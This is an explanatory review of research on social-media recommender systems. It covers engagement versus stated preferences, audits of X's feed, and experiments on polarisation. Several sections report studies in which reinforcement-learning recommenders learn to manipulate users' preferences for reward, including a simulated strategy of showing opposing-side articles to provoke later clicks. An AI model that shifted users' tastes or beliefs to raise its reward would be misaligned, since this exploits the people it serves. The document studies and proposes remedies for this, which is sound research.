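Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that publishing code has limits. Twitter kept the trained models and the data private to protect its users, so outsiders could not work out why a given post had reached a given person. The code also does not show how users respond to a feed, and those responses supply the data for the next round of predictions.

That loop can favour the tastes of whoever responds most. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small news site in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In one version, all participants shared a single list and an article rose with each click. In the other, political groups had largely separate lists, and an article got a large bonus if a reader highlighted it after clicking. People with more extreme views highlighted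 more, so the articles they chose rose and more moderate readers then clicked on them. Because the experiment changed the bonus and the lists together, their effects can't be separated. It also measured what people read, not whether their beliefs changed. Still, the result suggests why weighting replies heavily can change a feed even for people who never reply.

### When more engagement means less value

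*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) describes a difficulty common to all such systems. They predict clicks, but their makers hope to identify preferences. An earlier paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), examines what can happen when the two differ, using the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl, when she may have been hoping he would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine.

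The model splits a user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive: if an item grabs her, she goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. The other is reflective and gets to decide only when the impulse is absent. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self, as long as she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
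- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

Without impulses, she would view 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gain *v* − *W* from each. A longer session would then mean that she wanted more, and engagement would be a good guide to her welfare. Impulses add items after she has had enough. There is a probability *p* of one extra item, *p*² of a second and so on, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. It follows that:

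session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* makes the session longer and the user worse off. Raising *q* also makes it longer, but leaves her better off provided that *v* is greater than *W*. Suppose that a clip is worth 1.5 to Ruth while she still wants to watch and that the same time asleep is worth 1:

| Feed | Clips she values | Extra clips on impulse | Session length | Net value |
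|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More gripping (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile (*p* = 0.5, higher *q*) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Most gripping (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

A company that tested the second and third feeds against the original would see the same improvement, from 11 clips to 14, though one feed is worth more than five times as much to Ruth as the other. With the fourth feed, she would be better off not opening the app. The model assumes that her reflective self can foresee this, so she deletes the app. Engagement rises steadily as the feed becomes more gripping and then drops to zero, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly quits.

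The company in this model wants its users to be happy and harms them only because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. If that mistake is the cause of the harm, replacing advertising with subscriptions would not solve the problem by itself. But the model shows only that engagement and value can diverge. How often they do depends on *p* and *q*, which a company cannot work out from viewing time without other evidence, such as surveys. The model also assumes that Ruth's reflective self is her real self.

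### An audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues looked for this gap among 806 American Twitter users. Through each participant's browser, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

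The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological timeline varied. Compared with those tweets, the ones chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier, though by less (0.27 SD overall), and somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), but they felt slightly happier too.

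Asked what they wanted, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06 SD), but they preferred the chronological timeline's political tweets (0.18 SD). The evidence that engagement differs from what people want is therefore mainly about politics. For the rest of the feed, engagement appears to have been a tolerable guide. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so anyone looking only at behaviour would have counted the political tweets as part of a success.

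The audit covered a single period, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It also predates the Grok-based model and the current weights. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports newer research consistent with the audit's findings.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want to see instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that participant most wanted to see. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

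People may sincerely ask for a feed that flatters their own camp, which is a serious objection to relying on stated preferences. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets may avoid this problem, since it gave the researchers much less hostility without more one-sided content. They were also choosing from a very small pool. The engagement algorithm had picked half of it, and it may have held few civil posts from opponents.

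In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) got a more encouraging result from 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave most of the coins to reliable sources, but their reactions showed no such preference. In interviews, they also arranged feeds for an imagined user. These feeds featured more trustworthy sources than one ranked by total engagement and had about as much political variety.

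The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who did not have one. The task may also explain some of the variety. Someone designing a feed for a stranger, from posts that researchers have balanced politically, might be more open-minded than someone choosing what to read on the bus. Ruth also gives up nothing by spending her coins, so she might put them all on documentaries and never watch one. She might be grateful for a feed built on her answers, or find it dull.

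Another approach is to ask users about their general values instead of individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ran two experiments in 2025 with people's own X feeds. A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. Software then multiplied each score by its weight, added the results and sorted the posts by their totals, following the same steps as X. If Ruth set caring to 1, power to −1 and the other values to 0, a post that scored 5 for caring and 2 for power would get 3 points.

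In the first experiment, 141 people saw two feeds side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and identified their feed 63.4% of the time. Feeds ranked by several values were harder to recognise than feeds ranked by one. For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's (an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean identical order). X's ranking gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty.

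So the same calculation can serve very different goals, and users can have some say in which. But users who recognise a feed as their own are not necessarily better off with it, and these feeds only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already selected.

### How much is the user's own choice?

Much of what people see depends on whom they choose to follow. Milli and colleagues note that many people who watched extreme channels on YouTube had subscribed to them or arrived through links on other sites, which weakens the claim that recommendations led them there. The audit partly answers this objection by comparing the ranked timeline with posts from followed accounts. The algorithm selected angrier tweets than users' choices of whom to follow would have produced alone. However, people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so these choices partly reflect earlier rankings.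 Feeds may also contain more posts from strangers than users intend. According to MediaPost's *X* (2026), the company fixed a fault in July 2026 that may have increased the number of posts from accounts users did not follow.

Some ranking is unavoidable with so many posts, and even date order favours accounts that post constantly. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top half to the bottom half cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, yet participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice. Position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

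### Whether the gap is evidence of manipulation

People can act against their own wishes without being manipulated, as the crisps example shows. A difference between what Ruth watches and what she says she wants is therefore not enough to show that she is being manipulated, and each account of manipulation requires more than that.

Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it is hidden and deliberately exploits a weakness. People do not notice the influence in the Reddit experiment, but the only weakness it uses is their habit of looking at the top of a page first, which any ordering would use. The definition would fit better if the model had learned that Ruth answers insults when she is tired, though it would still be unclear whether the exploitation was deliberate.

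The view that manipulation undermines someone's decision-making power fits the model of the two selves better, because *p* is the probability that impulse prevents Ruth from deciding whether to stop. But the audit asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in front of them. Their answers don't measure *p*, because someone can dislike a political tweet after reading it without having lost control.

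On Klenk's account, a feed that is indifferent to Ruth's reasons is manipulative even without the gap. This is less clear when the ranking gives weight to "not interested" responses, because her objections then affect what she sees, although the company still decides how much.

The gap matters most for judging the company. In the model, the host who refills the bowl has made an honest mistake, but he would have less excuse if the guest had told him she wanted to stop. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, so the company has a way to ask users. Its responsibility then depends partly on whether it changes the weights when their answers contradict their clicks.

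## How optimising for the long run can change what users want

X's ranking score depends on how Ruth is likely to react to a post now. The score may be wrong about her tastes, but it does not reward changing them. A company could instead train its system to increase her total engagement over weeks or months. The system could then do better by showing her things that change what she likes, even if nobody at the company had thought of that.

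### A five-round example

Suppose a video app can offer Ruth two kinds of clip over five rounds. A is cookery, which she quite likes. B is a running feud between two streamers, which appeals to her a little less until she has seen one episode and wants to know what happens next. The figures show her engagement in each round:

| Content | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
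| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

A short-sighted system, which considers only the next round, shows A to Ruth, while a long-sighted one, which adds up engagement over all five rounds, shows her B. The long-sighted system is instructed only to maximise engagement, and it changes what Ruth wants because that produces the most engagement.

Researchers describe this formally by treating the user's preferences as part of the situation that the system acts on. In round 1, Ruth has preferences *u*₁ and the system shows her an item *x*₁. Her engagement *r* depends on both, and so do her preferences in round 2, *u*₂. The two goals are then:

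short-sighted: choose *x*₁ to maximise *r*(*u*₁, *x*₁)

long-sighted: choose *x*₁ to *x*₅ to maximise *r*(*u*₁, *x*₁) + *r*(*u*₂, *x*₂) + … + *r*(*u*₅, *x*₅)

Developers can pursue the second goal with reinforcement learning, using total engagement as the reward. The software can learn to show B to Ruth without representing her preferences, because people who saw B early on tended to watch more later.

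The horizon does not have to be long, because B is already ahead after two rounds (1.4 against 1.2). Developers usually give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, but B would win even if each round counted for only a third as much as the one before.

Short-sighted systems can change people too. If the app happened to show Ruth one episode of the feud, B would score higher in the next round, and the app would keep showing it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Suppose Ruth's tastes match a type of video only slightly, at 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and each viewing increases the pull of that type by a tenth. After 25 viewings the match is 0.74, and after 50 it is over 0.99. In this model, a system can turn a user's mild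 liking for almost any item into a strong one by repeatedly recommending it.

A longer horizon can also protect users. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the service less, and only a system that takes later visits into account will detect the loss. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

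### Predicting how a recommender will change people

A company might want to know what a new recommender would do to its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to find out from records that platforms already keep:

1. Collect histories of what the platform showed each user and what they chose.
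2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training tests each estimate by whether it correctly predicts the user's next choice, given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. Simulate the new recommender. Software generates the items it would show, draws a likely choice, adds both to the history and repeats the process, which gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop.

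The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could compare its estimates with the truth only in simulation. The users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences also made more consistent choices, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

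The table gives total engagement over a simulated session, followed by the value of the same choices according to the user's initial preferences and according to the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. The researchers call the latter natural shifts.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
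| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but it led users to choices that had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but not as far.

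The researchers propose the penalty in the last row as a remedy. They treat the initial preferences and the natural shifts as "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and train the recommender to do well on all three measures. The recommender then stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and ended up below that of the short-sighted system, so a company that depends on advertising would need a strong reason to accept the change.

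The remedy also depends on how much weight each measure gets. Suppose Ruth's tastes would have stayed the same if the app had shown her random clips. With equal weights, A scores 3.0 on all three measures, for a total of 9.0. B scores 4.1 by her preferences at the time and 2.5 on each of the other two measures, for a total of 9.1, so the app would still show her the feud. If the two safe measures count double, A scores higher, with 15.0 against 14.1. Somebody therefore has to decide how much extra engagement justifies changing a person's tastes.

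The forecasts can also be wrong. When Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on their simulated histories without the penalty, the neural network estimated its combined score on the three measures at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it made the harmful one look much safer than it was. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning could benefit from shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real service.

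### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem more precisely in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have led it to recommend something different in at least one situation had its recommendations been unable to affect the user's preferences. Ruth's long-sighted app meets this definition because it would have shown her cookery if the feud could not have hooked her.

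Their simulated recommender showed each user thirty political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a 75% chance.

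The software learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, although few users clicked on them. In the second half it returned to articles from the user's own side, which now got more clicks. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but not on centrists, because provoking them would not have increased clicks. It also used the strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

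The result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find and use a polarising effect if one exists. It is not evidence that real people respond this way, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation. A much cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar reward. A company might therefore lose little by ruling out tampering, but repeated training runs still arrived at the tampering strategy.

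### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for changing people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) mark some features of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say how they ought to be and easy to do harm by interfering with them. During training, software calculates future rewards as if these features had developed without the system's influence. In the simplest version, the calculation treats them as fixed.

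This works better than the equal-weight penalty in Ruth's case. If her tastes stay fixed in the calculation, B earns 0.5 in every round, or 2.5 in total, and loses to A. The app can still respond to changes it did not cause, so if a friend gets Ruth interested in the feud, it may show her the next episode.

However, users' preferences can still change when the system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if side effects are harmless, a condition the researchers call stability and regard as hard to prove. This condition fails, for example, if the content that most interests people with a certain world-view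 also happens to radicalise them.

Developers would also need a reliable causal model of how recommendations affect people and some way to observe their beliefs or tastes, and they would have to decide which features are delicate. The test protected users' interests but allowed the system to increase their loyalty to the service. Someone who thinks Ruth already opens the app too often might treat loyalty as delicate too.

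A related idea is to learn a model of the user's preferences once and reward the system according to that model. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model soon goes out of date. If Ruth becomes interested in politics of her own accord, the system will keep showing her very little political content.

Dean and Morgenstern suggest aiming for another kind of stability, by choosing a mixture of items whose effects on the user's preferences roughly cancel out. They prove that this can keep preferences almost unchanged if the catalogue is varied enough and the system can work out the user's initial preferences. But this does not suit people who use a service in order to change, such as those who want a language app to increase their interest in Italian.

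### Which preferences should count

All these remedies rely on some view of which preferences to serve, and each candidate has a serious flaw. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight. Three of them are easy to apply to Ruth:

| Whose judgement counts | A | B | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's in each round | 3.0 | 4.1 | It can pay to change her |
| Ruth's at the end | 3.0 | 4.5 | Any change is fine if it leaves her satisfied |
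| Ruth's at the start | 3.0 | 2.5 | She may have good reasons to change her mind |

Most recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use the first, because they count each click as it happens. The second is close to how developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies, which creates its own problems. The third can entrench a bad starting point, though it seems the safest. It can even make someone miserable, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system optimising for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

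Four of the other options limit or redirect the system's influence. It could serve the preferences people would have had without it, but then it could not help anyone improve on them. Its designers could forbid it to alter how preferences develop, but that might leave it with almost nothing to do. It could consider only the next step, but clickbait would still work. Or its designers could pick one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those a person would have without certain biases, and take responsibility for the choice.

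The last option lets the system act only if every version of the person it might bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with having no system. This rules out the feud, since the original Ruth objects, but it can also rule out nearly everything else. In one of the paper's examples, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories now but would want them if he became a believer. His two possible selves disagree about every exposure, so the rule never lets the system act.

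We cannot tell from the numbers alone who is right. If B were a series of chess lessons instead of a feud, the table would stay the same, yet many people would be glad that the app had optimised for the long run. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable.

The difference seems to lie partly in how the change comes about. The lessons might win Ruth over by showing her what is interesting about chess, while the feud uses cliffhangers to keep her watching whether or not she thinks it worth her time. Klenk's account of manipulation is about this difference, which none of the eight options measures. Asking Ruth afterwards whether she endorses her new taste is not enough, because the system may have shaped her answer. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, though she may not yet know what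 she would be missing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include people's preferences about changes to their own preferences. An app could at least ask Ruth whether she would like to become a chess player and, if she says nothing about the feud, treat that as a reason not to cultivate her interest in it.

### What deployed recommenders do

Reinforcement learning on months of engagement still seems unusual in practice. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that developers typically optimise recommenders for immediate feedback such as clicks. Long-term results are slow to appear, and it is hard to know which of hundreds of recommendations caused them.

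Large companies therefore tend to look for early signs of long-term success and reward those. Netflix does this in *GenRec* (2026), a recommender built on a language model. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with later outcomes, and training gives more weight to the kinds that score well. Netflix chose this over full reinforcement learning because it is cheaper, more stable and easier to maintain.

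Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has published more detail in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two. People who had saved images or followed a chain of related ones, which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole", were more likely to make this change, while those who had skimmed many topics were less likely to, once the researchers allowed for how much people saw. In its home feed, search results, related images and notifications, Pinterest now rewards recommendations that encourage the behaviour linked to more frequent use.

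Pinterest is thus trying to change how often people come back, using a reward it can measure within a single session. That is close to the long-sighted goal in the example, but a person may return more often because she finds the service more useful, without her tastes having changed. Many of the links in the study are only correlations, as Wang and colleagues say of their finding that people return sooner after longer sessions.

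Some companies do use reinforcement learning on a large scale. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test of it on 40 million users of a video platform. Compared with a system that considered one step at a time, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number of views lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The system optimised only within a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system with a longer horizon at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, which rewards the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024, the company tried it on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

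These gains are real, and the one from *RecoMind* is large. But both better recommendations and changes in what people want would be expected to produce such gains, and counts of views, saves and return visits cannot distinguish between these causes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice, and these results do not measure it either.

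### Whether A/B testing creates the same pressure

A company can pursue long-term engagement without training any model to do so. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of its service to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the version that does better. If Ruth's app tested A against B over five rounds, B would win by 4.1 to 3.0. This would happen even if every model in the app predicted only the next click, because the people choosing between versions would compare results over all five rounds.

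In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated something similar with twenty recommenders, each trained only to predict the next click. Every ten steps, an automated process replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Users became more interested in whatever topic they saw, and visited more often if they liked what they got. Adding the selection process made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and changed the mix of users faster. The process selected for accuracy, whether it came from predicting well or from ending up with users who were easier to predict.

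The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each recommender to a different set of users at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, preferences drifted less at first and more later.

Real A/B tests can last long enough for habits to form. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test on Pinterest with about 12 million people in each group. The test judged a new ranking model partly by whether users came back to images they had saved. But the selection pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation. Krueger and colleagues found in their simpler tests that selection had more effect when more systems competed and were replaced more often, whereas a platform compares a few versions over weeks. Engineers can also reject a winning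 version if they dislike how it won.

Companies could check for such changes at little cost. After a test, they could give both groups the same feed for a few weeks. If the people who had seen B still chose more of it than the others did, the test had changed their tastes or habits. The company could then ask them whether they were glad of the change.

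## What experiments show about feeds, opinions and compulsive use

Public debate often treats three claims as one: that feeds change people's opinions, that they keep people online longer than they want, and that they make people unhappy. Any of these can be true without the others. Ruth might change her mind about a war because of good arguments in her feed. She might stay online later than she planned without being less happy with her life, or become miserable reading posts she intended to read. Researchers have tested all three claims on real users, with quite different results.

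### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and a group of university researchers ran several large experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which randomly selected volunteers got a feed with the newest posts first for three months, while the others kept the usual algorithm. People with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

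Their opinions did not measurably change. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters). Surveys often measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Related experiments had similar results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes one that removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and another that cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation. Allcott and colleagues found that removing political advertisements during the same election made no visible difference either.

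Meta helped choose the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, thought this had reduced the researchers' independence, though he also considered the studies rigorous. Three months may also be too short for opinions to change, and people are hard to persuade during a presidential campaign. The volunteers' friends kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and passed on.

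### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without the platform's help. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

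Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
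| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those on the right are. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison on the right included about 3,760 people and the one in the middle only about 1,200. The smaller sample makes the estimates for turning the algorithm on imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the question about Trump runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. But an index combining all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (SD), a change that chance alone would rarely produce.

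People's views shifted on particular questions, but turning the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarisation (how much they disliked their political opponents). The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first hundred posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The ranked feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

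People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

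### Why turning a feed off can mislead

This mechanism could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on opinions. Suppose a ranked feed raises the share of users who hold some opinion from 20% to 25% in their first two months, mostly by introducing them to accounts they go on to follow. A year later, researchers move half of these users to a chronological feed. Both halves still follow the same accounts, and 25% of each still hold the opinion, so the researchers find no effect. That result is correct for the effect of leaving the ranked feed, but it doesn't include the five-point rise the feed caused earlier.

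Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether avoid this problem, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study. In 2020, quitting appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

None of this proves that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's opinions before 2020. The people who turned X's algorithm on were unusual because they had previously chosen to avoid it. They were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but the two groups might also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

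Platforms could easily run a better test by keeping some new users off the ranked feed from the start and comparing them with everyone else a year later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) similarly recommends that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results.

The conservative direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributes it to the promotion of engaging posts, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. X has since changed its ranking model, so the effect could now be larger, smaller or reversed.

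Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily weaken their independent judgement. The people in this study read posts, decided whom to follow and may have found some of the arguments convincing. The feed also cut news posts by more than half, which is more worrying for autonomy. A user can disagree with an activist's post, but she cannot weigh a report she never sees, and she might not realise that the feed has left it out. This could make people's judgement worse, depending on what the missing reports would have told them, which the experiment did not test.

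### Changing which political posts people see

The chronological feed is a crude comparison because it changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of one kind of post. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them.

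In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds as they loaded. After three days without changes, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more for another, each with its own control group. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their controls did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

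The results are only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The two effects were also oddly similar in size, given that one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more. In short surveys within the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

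The experiment shows that a platform could make people feel warmer or colder towards their opponents without most of them noticing, though not that X was doing so. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so an algorithm that maximises engagement would not necessarily favour hostile posts over other political posts.

A larger trial suggests that better ranking has modest effects even after several months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers between September 2024 and February 2025. One algorithm promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarisation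 by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

The altered feeds led people to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the software added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same algorithms might have a larger effect if platforms adopted them.

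### YouTube and radicalisation

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. For this to happen, recommendations would have to become more extreme as people follow them, and watching the videos would have to change people's views.

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested the first requirement with 100,000 automated accounts that imitated viewers. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology as the accounts followed them. However, a growing proportion came from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

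*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations change people's views. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each of the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four suggestions shared the political slant of the video they had just seen. Others got two from each side. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned people to watch a series of videos that were either equally extreme or increasingly extreme.

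Across four experiments with 8,883 participants, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed but had no detectable polarising effect on their political attitudes. The first video did influence moderates, so the method could detect some persuasion.

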